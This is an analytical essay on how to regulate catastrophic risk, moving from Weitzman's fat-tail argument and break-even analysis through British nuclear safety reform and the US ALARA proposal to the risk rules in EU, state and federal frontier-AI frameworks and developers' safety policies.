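The worked case fixed the size of the disaster at a million deaths. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some dangers the expected loss has no upper limit, which makes ordinary cost-benefit calculations unreliable. He called this result the dismal theorem.

How much the largest disasters add to expected deaths depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, or one death a year on average. If accidents ten times as deadly are 100 times less likely, they add only a tenth of a death a year, and even larger ones add less, so the total stays close to 1.1. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident only ten times less likely, every step adds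 another death a year. If it makes the accident only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before. In a fat-tailed distribution like this, the largest possible disaster contributes more than all the smaller ones together.

Weitzman showed that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. When people have only a few observations from which to infer how much a quantity varies, they must allow for the possibility that it varies much more than it appears to. They therefore can't dismiss extreme values as readily as they often could if they knew the variation.

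He combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In one common version, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their income, and 10,000 times as much to those who have lost 99%. If each larger loss is only ten times less likely than the one before, a 99% loss counts for ten times as much in the average as a 90% loss, and a 99.9% loss counts for ten times as much again. The average grows without limit as larger losses are included, so society should apparently give up almost everything now to have slightly more in the worst case.

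Weitzman did not recommend this. An analyst can make the sum finite by assuming an upper limit on the loss, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit, and no data support choosing one limit over another. His paper was about climate change, though it mentioned runaway computer systems among other dangers that might have fat tails.

If a regulator took the theorem literally and treated *L* as infinite, Δ*p* · *L* would be infinite for any measure with the slightest chance of helping, so CBA and gross disproportion would both require every such measure at any price. The disproportion factor would no longer matter, because ten times infinity is still infinity. Return on investment would give the same answers as before, since a company can't lose more than it is worth.

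The calculation would also stop distinguishing good measures from bad ones. A delay might slightly reduce the risk from one developer's model but slightly raise the chance that a careless rival causes a disaster first. Its benefit and its cost would both be infinite. The regulator could still choose whichever option made catastrophe less likely, but would then have to give up every benefit of AI to reduce the probability by one in a trillion.

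Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as people approach having nothing. If the second condition held, people would pay almost anything to avoid a minute chance of ruin, but they don't; governments spend only modest sums on tracking asteroids, for example. When Nordhaus tested extreme assumptions in his own model of the climate and the economy, catastrophe occurred only if several things went wrong at once, including governments failing to respond as the evidence came in.

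Nordhaus's objections to an infinite loss apply well to AI. If regulators value lives in the usual way, even human extinction has a finite cost to people now alive. Eight billion people at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, which is a high estimate because most of the world is poorer than the United States. His point about governments responding in time is less reassuring for AI, because governments have decades to react to a warming climate, while developers now release more capable models every few months.

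Putting a finite value on extinction makes a large difference when the risk is tiny. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, discusses the fear that a particle collider in New York might destroy the Earth, and considers a standard that would keep the yearly chance far below one in a quadrillion. If extinction is valued at a loss of $80 quadrillion, a yearly risk of one in a quadrillion has an expected cost of $80 a year. The paper accepts that some kinds of cost-benefit analysis would find this standard too strict. It also makes the fair point that cost-benefit analysis can never show that a risk is negligible, only that the benefits justify it.

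Large spending on AI safety can be justified without assuming an infinite loss. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the chance that AI causes extinction, and finds that the amount is high even when the chance is low. Jones's 2025 model, despite its errors, also showed how valuable even a small reduction in risk could be.

Weitzman's argument is still a good reason not to rely on a single total. Analysts can show how the result changes as they raise the maximum loss they assume. If it keeps changing, a regulator can set a limit on risk and look for the cheapest way to meet it, so fat tails strengthen the case for risk thresholds. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Sunstein, who usually defends cost-benefit analysis, takes a similar view and asks only that measures against catastrophe be cost-effective.

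### Working backward from the cost

Analysts can also use break-even analysis, which leaves the probability unknown and asks how high it must be for a measure to be worth its cost. The US Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, because nobody can say how likely an attack is.

If a measure removes a fraction *r* of the risk, it breaks even when the original probability is *C* ÷ (*k* · *r* · *L*), with *k* equal to 1 for CBA. For the $2 billion measure in the worked case, this gives:

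| Rule | Break-even chance per year | With users' $4 billion loss included |
|---|---|---|
| Return on investment | 1 in 25 | 1 in 25 |
| Social CBA | 1 in 2,500 | About 1 in 830 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of ten | 1 in 25,000 | About 1 in 8,300 |

Someone who is certain that the chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,500, or certain that it is below 1 in 25,000, doesn't need a more precise estimate, because CBA and gross disproportion agree. Between those figures, the choice of rule matters. A developer that considers only its own return would refuse the safety measure unless it thought the chance of disaster was at least 4% a year.

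Break-even analysis is most informative when the potential disaster is very large. Take the lowest of the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for an AI catastrophe by 2030, the median expert's 0.08% if AI progress is slow:

1. From the survey to the end of 2030 is about four and a half years, so the chance is roughly 1 in 5,600 a year.
2. If five developers contribute equally, each is responsible for about 1 in 28,000.
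3. The catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. At $10 million each, the loss is $8 quadrillion.
4. One developer's share of the expected loss is therefore about $290 billion a year.
5. A $2 billion measure is worth its cost if it removes 0.7% of that developer's risk.

A regulator who counted only American deaths would require the measure to remove about 17% of the risk instead. With either count, the dispute is now about whether a particular safeguard works, which engineers can at least investigate.

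The disproportion factor adds little here, because many measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. It matters more if the experts' estimates are far too high. Again counting deaths worldwide, if the true chance were 100 times lower than they estimate, the measure would have to remove 70% of the risk to pass the ordinary test, but only 7% with a disproportion factor of ten.

Break-even analysis therefore helps CBA most, because it can settle a case when the probability is unknown. It also makes gross disproportion easier to enforce. An inspector can tell the developer in the worked case that it must adopt the measure unless it proves that the probability is below 1 in 25,000. A developer whose own experts' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 can't prove this.

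The method has two weaknesses. Few people can sense the difference between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 2.5 million, so they may assume the true chance is above any very small number. Advocates can also justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster. Starting the analysis from a detailed account of how the disaster would happen reduces both problems. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write such accounts and that insurance experts separately estimate the probability and the damage. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta.

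### Waiting for better evidence

Sometimes a developer can learn more before it decides. If the three probabilities in the worked case are equally likely, the measure is worth $1.85 billion a year on average, slightly less than its cost, so it fails a cost-benefit test. But a study might reveal the true probability. If that were 1 in 1,000, the developer would buy the measure, and society would gain $5 billion a year for $2 billion, a net gain of $3 billion. The chance of that result is one in three, so such a study is worth $1 billion a year to society.

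How much the developer wants the study depends on the rule:

- Under return on investment, the study is worth nothing, because the developer would refuse the measure at all three probabilities.
- Under CBA, the developer is better off not knowing. It can refuse the measure now, and the study has a one in three chance of leaving it with a $2 billion bill.
- Under gross disproportion, the developer has to buy the measure unless it can prove that the risk is low. The study has a one in three chance of saving it $2 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to $667 million a year for the answer.

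Putting the burden of proof on the company gives it a reason to pay for research, but also a reason to hope for a particular result. Someone else should therefore do the research.

The Active Site trial shows how much a real study can change estimates of risk. After forecasters learned how little AI had helped the novices, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, this lowers the expected loss by $1 billion a year. Parry and colleagues also found that the forecasters agreed much more closely than before, partly because they had seen each other's answers.

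The trial is a limited guide to policy. Judging by the percentages, only about four people with AI and five without it finished all the tasks, so chance could have hidden a modest effect. The trial also tested models from the summer of 2025. The forecasters said they would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Developers could rely on the study only if researchers repeated it regularly.

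Whether to wait for a study depends on what the developer can undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when a choice is permanent and better information is coming, keeping the alternative open has a value of its own. For example, a developer can stop selling access to a model on its own computers, but it can't take back weights it has published for anyone to copy.

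Suppose that a model would bring its developer and users $6 billion a year for ten years. Its yearly chance of killing a million people is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and a one-year study would reveal which. Without discounting, the average net benefit to society is:

| Choice | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $23 billion |
| Study first, then publish unless the chance is 1 in 1,000 | $33 billion |
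| Sell access now, then stop after a year if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | $35 billion |

Publishing the weights right away passes a cost-benefit test because the net benefit is positive. The analyst can see that it is a mistake only by comparing it with waiting. Waiting costs society about $2 billion if the developer keeps control of the model and can withdraw it.

The same reasoning can favor delaying an expensive safety measure. A developer that builds a secure data center can't recover the money if the danger proves small, but it can switch off a filter. While the danger is still being studied, a developer should prefer safeguards it can later remove, provided they protect people nearly as well.

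## What nuclear regulation shows about overspending on safety

British nuclear power is the best place to look for the waste that economists expect the gross disproportion test to cause. Its operators have worked under the test for decades, and in 2025 a government taskforce looked for cases in which they had spent too much.

John Fingleton, an economist and former head of Britain's competition regulator, led the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, put much of the blame on regulation, and made 47 recommendations.

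### How standards rise

According to Fingleton, the ALARP duty "sometimes functions as a ratchet", so companies keep reducing risks even when the benefit is negligible. Much of the ratchet comes from relevant good practice. The designers of a new plant add a safeguard and describe it in their safety case. Inspectors and other companies then treat it as the standard for the next plant. The designers of that plant may add something more, so requirements rise even though the danger has not increased.

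Companies rarely argue that a safeguard is grossly disproportionate, because they fear delay and a bad reputation with the regulator. Many also face little competition, so they gain little by cutting costs. One company told the Taskforce that it had decided against modular manufacturing partly because it thought the regulator would disapprove, though the regulator said nobody had asked. Modular manufacturing could have saved substantial time and money.

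Suppose an inspector suggests a safeguard that costs £8 million and prevents £500,000 of harm. Even with a disproportion factor of ten, the company would have to spend at most £5 million, so it is entitled to refuse. But if proving this takes six months and each month of delay costs £2 million, refusing costs £12 million. The company might therefore give in and save £4 million, even though the safeguard is worth a sixteenth of its price. Lowering the disproportion factor would not change this choice, but a regulator could change it by settling the argument in three months, because refusing would then cost only £6 million.

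### The reactor cases

Two of Fingleton's cases concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted to British regulators for approval. During the assessment, the designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. The change was expensive, and it reduced radiation by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit, which is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year for a member of the public.

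Fingleton doesn't give the price of the filters, but his other figures allow a rough estimate of their value. Radiation experts usually assume that each mSv adds about 0.005 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Suppose the filters spared 10,000 neighbors 0.0001 mSv each, every year for 60 years. They would prevent 0.003 deaths, worth £7,500 at £2.5 million per death. Even with a disproportion factor of ten, the gross disproportion test allowed Hitachi-GE to leave the filters out if they cost more than £75,000.

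The second case was a dispute about how high a crane may lift its load. The reactor's spent fuel pool is on the operating deck, as is normal for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected. They cited a 30-centimeter lift limit from Sizewell B as good practice, but that plant has a fundamentally different design. One alternative they raised was a ramp that needed a 230-meter structure and would have meant redesigning the whole site. Fingleton calls the alternatives grossly disproportionate and says that some would have increased the risk. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, but only after the dispute had taken much time and money.

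In the third case, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, successfully argued for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility. This saved nine months and about £94 million in capital costs. The existing law allowed the change, so it did not require the extra spending.

The cases are weaker evidence than an audit would be. Fingleton does not cite the documents behind them, partly so that people would speak openly. Outsiders therefore can't check the £94 million figure or learn how the regulators would respond. A taskforce looking for waste will also tend to hear about waste, since nobody had a reason to send it examples of cheap safeguards that companies had wrongly refused.

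Another well-known example is the fish protection at the Hinkley Point C power station. *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) reports that three measures will cost more than $926 million, or about £700 million. One of them, a network of underwater speakers, should save fewer than one salmon a year, along with 18 Allis shad and between 100 and 528 twaite shad. The measures may well be a poor use of money, but they came from the plant's planning and environmental approvals, not from an inspector applying ALARP's gross disproportion test.

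### The radiation target

The strongest evidence of a ratchet is a number in ONR's guidance. Until 2026 its Basic Safety Objective for people living near a nuclear site was 0.02 mSv a year. Fingleton explains where the figure came from:

1. HSE treats a 1 in a million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable.
2. Under the linear no-threshold model, any dose of radiation carries some risk, and the risk rises in proportion to the dose. Each mSv adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer.
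3. A 1 in a million risk therefore corresponds to one-fiftieth of a mSv, or 0.02 mSv.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv of radiation a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall, where radon gas is common, the average is 8.3 mSv. A single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly objective.

Whether a smaller dose is worth paying for depends on the price, so these comparisons don't settle it, even though they make the target look absurd. Reducing a neighbor's dose from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv a year lowers the risk of death by 4 in a million, which is worth £10 a year at £2.5 million per death. For 1,000 neighbors, a plant should spend up to £10,000 a year on the reduction, or £20,000 with the factor of two that John Locke suggested for low risks to the public. The low target is reasonable if an engineer can achieve it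 for that amount, but not if it means redesigning a building.

The history of the targets is harder to defend. In 2006 the nuclear inspectorate, then part of HSE, lowered its dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. The change worked as a ratchet, because the inspectorate tightened the standard in response to good performance. Falling doses did show that some plants could operate with less radiation exposure, and other plants may be able to do the same.

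Defenders of the old objective say it only told inspectors when to stop asking for more. Fingleton replies that the guidance also described the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so companies designed their plants to meet them.

### Recommendation 8

Fingleton proposed that the government replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. Under Fingleton's Recommendation 8, new regulations would tell companies and courts to consider six things:

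- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from ministers or the regulator
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, wholly or partly

One argument for the change is that the law is unclear, since Lord Mance criticized a similar gloss on the statute in *Baker*. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, presents the recommendation as a way to act on that criticism. The firm had made a submission to the Taskforce on the subject. Fingleton also argues that Britain is an outlier because other countries don't use gross disproportion. That may be true of nuclear regulation, but Australia and New Zealand have the test in their general safety statutes.

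The recommendation to remove the word "gross" fits the case studies poorly. According to Fingleton, the disproportion factor is currently ten for a plant at the Basic Safety Level, where the risk is barely tolerable, and falls to one at the Basic Safety Objective, where the test is the same as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Removing "gross" would therefore change little for filters and tiny doses, and would make the most difference where the risk is high.

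Suppose a plant exposes 1,000 neighbors to a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death each, the most that HSE tolerates. A measure that halved the risk would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, a benefit worth £125,000. With a disproportion factor of ten, the operator would have to adopt the measure if it cost up to £1.25 million a year. If "proportionate" meant that cost should not exceed benefit, that limit would fall to £125,000. None of the three cases suggests that operators overspend on risks of this size.

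A court could avoid that result, because the list includes the likelihood and scale of the harm, and a judge might demand more when these are large. But the six factors have no weights, so a company that does not know how far costs must exceed benefits for the disproportion to be "gross" will not know what "proportionate" means either. The list also omits how well the danger is understood, which the Australian and New Zealand statutes include.

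The sixth factor would let a company count what the public loses, which it can't currently do. Fingleton estimates that one Hinkley Point C reactor could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. If a safety dispute delayed the reactor by a year, power stations would burn that gas, and the pollution would harm people's health.

### What has happened since

The UK government replied in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation*, which promised a consultation on Recommendation 8 by the summer and final decisions on any changes before the end of the year. It left unclear what the change would be. In the main text, the government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, which would keep the test. In an annex, it promises to clarify "the legal definition of proportionality", taking Fingleton's list into account, which might replace the test. The main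 text also states the existing test backward, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

Ministers added that the new definition must not reduce the protection of workers or the public. If they keep that promise, the definition can save money only by stopping companies from doing more than the law already requires.

The government also promised a panel of experts to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry by June 2026. The panel would not change HSE's general framework, the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model. ONR (2026) was still waiting for the panel's findings when it opened a consultation on its own guidance on July 27.

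ONR's proposals deal with the radiation target more directly than Recommendation 8 does. They would raise the figure for the public from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the figure for on-site employees who don't work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. Basic Safety Objectives would become "Regulatory Focus Levels". ONR states that these are not targets for companies, and that inspectors should not ask for more once a plant meets them. On the linear model, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The increase for the public is about the dose from one transatlantic flight a year. ONR took comments until September 18 and plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

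Other reforms have moved slowly. The Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, later described the same ten as implemented, which is a stronger claim. ONR did publish a policy in September explaining that relevant good practice is a regulator's concept that the law does not prescribe.

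World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), from September, and Bradstock's account from late November mention neither a consultation on gross disproportion nor a new legal definition. Unless the government has already consulted, it is very unlikely to finish by the end of the year. Its deadline for all the reforms is the end of 2027.

### The American proposal

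The United States has a related rule called ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". Companies and hospitals that use radiation must stay within the legal dose limits and also reduce doses further where that is reasonable, taking economic and social factors into account. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, describes ALARA as a foundational principle of the past 50 years that other countries have adopted.

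In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In the order, quoted by the American Institute of Physics, he complained that ALARA and the linear no-threshold model "produce irrational results", such as requiring plants to protect people from radiation below naturally occurring levels.

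The NRC published its proposal in the Federal Register on July 15, 2026, and took comments until August 31, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The NRC says in the proposal that the linear model may lead companies to take overly conservative measures at low doses. The proposal would remove ALARA from the NRC's regulations and apply a "less-subjective, graded approach" to doses below the legal limits.

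The NRC (2026) says existing dose limits for workers and the public would stay, but *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) lists higher public dose and effluent thresholds among the changes. Both descriptions can be right if the higher thresholds are below the legal limits.

The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the NRC found no alternative model of the risk with enough scientific support to be ready for use in regulation. Under the proposed rule, the commission would therefore keep assuming that small doses of radiation do some harm, but would ask companies to do less to reduce them.

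If the graded approach required nothing below the legal limit, it could leave cheap improvements undone. The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, which carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of death on the linear model. Suppose a plant exposed 1,000 people to that dose and could halve it with shielding that cost $50,000 a year. The shielding would prevent 0.025 deaths a year, worth $250,000 at $10 million per life, but the plant could refuse to install it. ALARA at least makes companies look for such measures.

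### Whether the test is to blame

The American dispute complicates the case against gross disproportion. ALARA has no disproportion factor, yet its critics also complain that companies spend too much on doses too small to matter. Britain and the United States both tell companies to keep reducing risk, and both use a model in which no dose is entirely safe. These two features are enough to make safety requirements keep tightening unless someone sets a limit.

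Fingleton's own findings also suggest that the gross disproportion test isn't the cause of the overspending. He writes that many costly measures "far exceed ALARP requirements", so the companies were doing more than they legally had to. He also found that operators often calculate the risk but seldom the cost, and justify most of their decisions with qualitative arguments. This means there is usually no cost-benefit calculation for a disproportion factor to inflate. He recommends that operators use cost-benefit analysis more and that regulators be ready to act on it, which would work under the existing test.

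Some of the expense is unrelated to how much safety is required. At a decommissioned reactor at Winfrith, a change of regulator forced the operator to obtain a second asbestos license after four years of work, even though the work itself did not change. The delay and its knock-on effects cost about £8.5 million. According to the UK government, Britain also went 22 years between starting up Sizewell B and breaking ground at Hinkley Point C, and lost much of its skilled workforce in the meantime.

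ONR blames behavior more than law. In its September 2025 reply to the Taskforce, ONR (2025) agreed that companies should challenge it more often and said it was considering how to reassure them that a challenge would not cause delay. It gave the example of Sellafield, where senior people from six organizations, including the operator and its regulators, meet to remove obstacles to cleaning up the site. In ONR's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026), a forum of nuclear chief executives also says that the industry's own approach must change.

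The test also contributes to overspending, though. Since no court has fixed the ratio and a wrong guess is a crime, a cautious manager will spend well beyond what the test probably requires. Defining the ratio could reduce this overspending, even if the definition kept the factor of ten for high risks.

Fingleton himself says that the industry has an excellent safety record and expert, independent regulators, as supporters of the present system can point out. But a good record doesn't show that the last pound was well spent, because a plant with a useless filter is as safe as one without it. It also doesn't show that the industry can relax. nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026) reports that ONR's chief inspector judged the industry safe in October 2026 but found its performance variable. He listed industrial safety shortfalls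 at Sellafield and cyber security below the expected level, so an industry can evidently spend too much on reducing tiny doses of radiation while spending too little on preventing ordinary accidents.

Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers have raised a different objection. Their *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) argues that caution in the nuclear industry is "a foundational principle" because failure could be catastrophic. If ministers treat caution as inefficiency, they change what counts as proportionate. They may also pressure a regulator that is meant to be independent, and opponents could then challenge its decisions in court. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, also from 39 Essex Chambers, adds that risks which would stop a license application today may be acceptable in future.

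*A new path for nuclear*, an article in the British Safety Council's magazine, partly agrees with the critics of the test. It says that the industry pursues zero risk and pushes ALARP "to its limit" because people fear the consequences of a nuclear failure so much. It complains of over-engineering against secondary risks, and notes that the reactor core is only a small part of a site where people also weld and do carpentry.

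### What carries over to frontier AI

The nuclear complaints concern very small risks that engineers can measure, but the worst risks from frontier AI are neither very small nor measurable. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's lowest figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030 implies that each person has at least a 1 in 56,000 chance per year of dying in one, about 18 times the risk corresponding to the 0.02 mSv target. If five developers contribute equally, each imposes more than three times the risk at that target.

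If the experts are wrong and the danger is far smaller, British practice allows a lower factor, but the developer would first have to show that the risk was that low. No AI developer can yet say how much a safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe, whereas Hitachi-GE could state the dose its filters removed in ten-thousandths of a mSv.

Frontier AI developers also have less incentive to overspend on safety than British nuclear companies, which often face little competition and pass much of the cost on to taxpayers and electricity customers. An AI developer that buys a useless safeguard loses profit or the use of chips that it could have used for training. It therefore has good reason to resist, and a regulator should worry more that it will refuse too many safeguards.

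That could change if developers needed approval before each release. If contesting an inspector's demand delayed a model for a month, and the model brought in 1% of OpenAI's sales, the company would do better to accept any demand that cost less than about $22 million, however little it achieved. An AI regulator could reduce this waste by setting deadlines for its own decisions and letting developers appeal quickly to someone else.

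The lift-height dispute shows how good practice can be misapplied. Inspectors applied a limit from one reactor to another with a different design. AI models change much faster than reactors, so a control that made sense for one model may be useless for its successor. A regulator could require a fresh justification for each accepted practice after a year or two, with evidence that it still reduces risk. Otherwise old controls will accumulate, and staff will have less time for the ones that matter.

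ONR's Regulatory Focus Levels would also be useful for smaller AI harms that developers can count, such as leaks of customer data or harmful answers that get past a filter. A regulator could choose an incident rate below which its inspectors stop asking for improvements, and compare it with the actual rate. It couldn't do the same for catastrophic misuse or loss of control until someone could measure those risks well enough to know when a model was below the chosen level.

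## What frontier AI developers have to justify today

A British nuclear operator has to explain to an inspector why it did not make its plant safer. None of the main laws written for frontier AI requires quite the same of developers. The European Union comes closest, with a risk limit that each developer sets for itself, while American states mostly require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

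### The European Union's "acceptable" risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. The Act doesn't state how much risk may remain. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done.

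The code contains a decision rule. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may keep developing, selling or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then reassess the risks. The rule does not mention cost, so in form it is a risk threshold.

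But the developer decides what is acceptable. For each major risk it has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and justify how these levels keep the risk acceptable. It must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but it may express these estimates in words such as "moderate". Under the code, one developer could accept a risk ten times higher than HSE's limit for the public while another insisted on one ten times lower, without either having to state a number.

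The developer must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may miss some of a model's abilities and attackers may get around its safeguards. Like a disproportion factor, the margin can require more safety than the developer's risk estimate alone would. If a developer would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and its estimates could be ten times too low, it should proceed only when the estimate is below 1 in 100,000. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

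Developers can still consider cost when they choose their criteria, since the code does not rule out cost-benefit analysis at that stage. The code's opening principles also encourage safeguards that block dangerous biology without unduly limiting medical research. Under another, more cautious principle, developers will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This places the burden of proof on the developer, as British law does, but the developer has to show that the method rules out the risk rather than prove something about cost.

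Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of annualized revenue from the second quarter of 2026 would be about $800 million. To fine a developer for accepting too much risk, the Commission would have to show that the developer failed to mitigate the risk adequately, and the Act contains no figure for judging this.

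### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what safeguards it then applies. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The Governor of California (2025) also presented the framework as a transparency requirement.

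The law is more than a disclosure rule because developers must "comply with" what they promise, but this also exposes them to more legal risk if they promise more. A developer that promises a filter that stops 98% of dangerous requests and achieves only 95% has broken the law, while one that promises only to consider using filters can comply without having any.

California and New York both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). HSE's limit for large industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years. The two states leave developers to decide how unlikely such an incident must be.

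New York briefly had a stronger rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it. The original law banned developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. A court applying the ban could have asked whether the developer had refused a safeguard that was worth its cost, much as under the Hand formula. Lawmakers removed both the ban and the audit in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

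A little of the old standard remains in the legislature's statement of intent. In the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, lawmakers write that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The duties that follow concern publishing, reporting and keeping to the framework.

The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. If a delay cost OpenAI 1% of its sales, or about $22 million a month, the $1 million maximum would equal only a day and a half of lost sales. A company that considered only the fine would break a promise to delay. It might still keep the promise, either to protect its reputation or because the Act leaves other laws in place and a plaintiff could use the broken promise as evidence of negligence.

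Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The federal testing framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that this amounts to licensing in practice.

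On paper, then, developers only share information, and they do so voluntarily. In practice, officials can stop a release, as they would under a risk threshold. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without a published standard, a developer can't tell how much safety would satisfy the government, or whether officials take a model's benefits into account.

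### What the governments calculated

The European Commission estimated some of the AI Act's costs when it proposed the law in 2021. A company selling an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The Commission described the main benefits, such as fewer violations of fundamental rights, but did not estimate their monetary value. It had products such as hiring software in mind. The European Parliament and the member states added the duties on frontier models after the proposal.

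American law did not require a full analysis either. California's agencies have to assess the economic effects of their major regulations, but that requirement did not apply to SB 53 because it is a statute. Executive Order 12866 covers significant federal rules, which do not include voluntary frameworks. If New York's Department of Financial Services uses its power under the RAISE Act to write further rules, it will have to publish an impact statement that includes costs.

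A break-even calculation would be a reasonable substitute. Suppose, using invented figures, that state laws cost ten developers $20 million a year each, or $200 million in total. If the laws prevented only disasters costing $1 billion, they would have to lower the yearly chance of one by 20 percentage points to break even. If they helped prevent a disaster that killed a million people, a reduction of 0.002 percentage points would be enough. The case for these laws therefore depends on whether publishing a safety policy helps prevent the worst outcomes. Neither state's definition of catastrophic risk distinguishes those outcomes from an accident that injures 51 people.

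### What the companies have promised

The wording of company policies matters because the state laws enforce each developer's own framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) presents such policies alongside the EU code. It lists a policy for five of the eight developers it covers and none for the other three, which are all Chinese.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "High" capability needs them before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. "Minimize" suggests reducing the risk as far as possible, but "sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop earlier, and the framework doesn't define that point by a probability or a comparison of costs. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of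 dollars of damage, so an incident can count as catastrophic under California law but fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. When the company announced the September 2025 version, it said the analysis must show that risks had fallen to "manageable levels". In the first version, from 2024, it also wrote of balancing reducing risk against access and innovation. This balancing is the closest any of the three companies comes to a cost-benefit test, but Google DeepMind gave no method for doing it.

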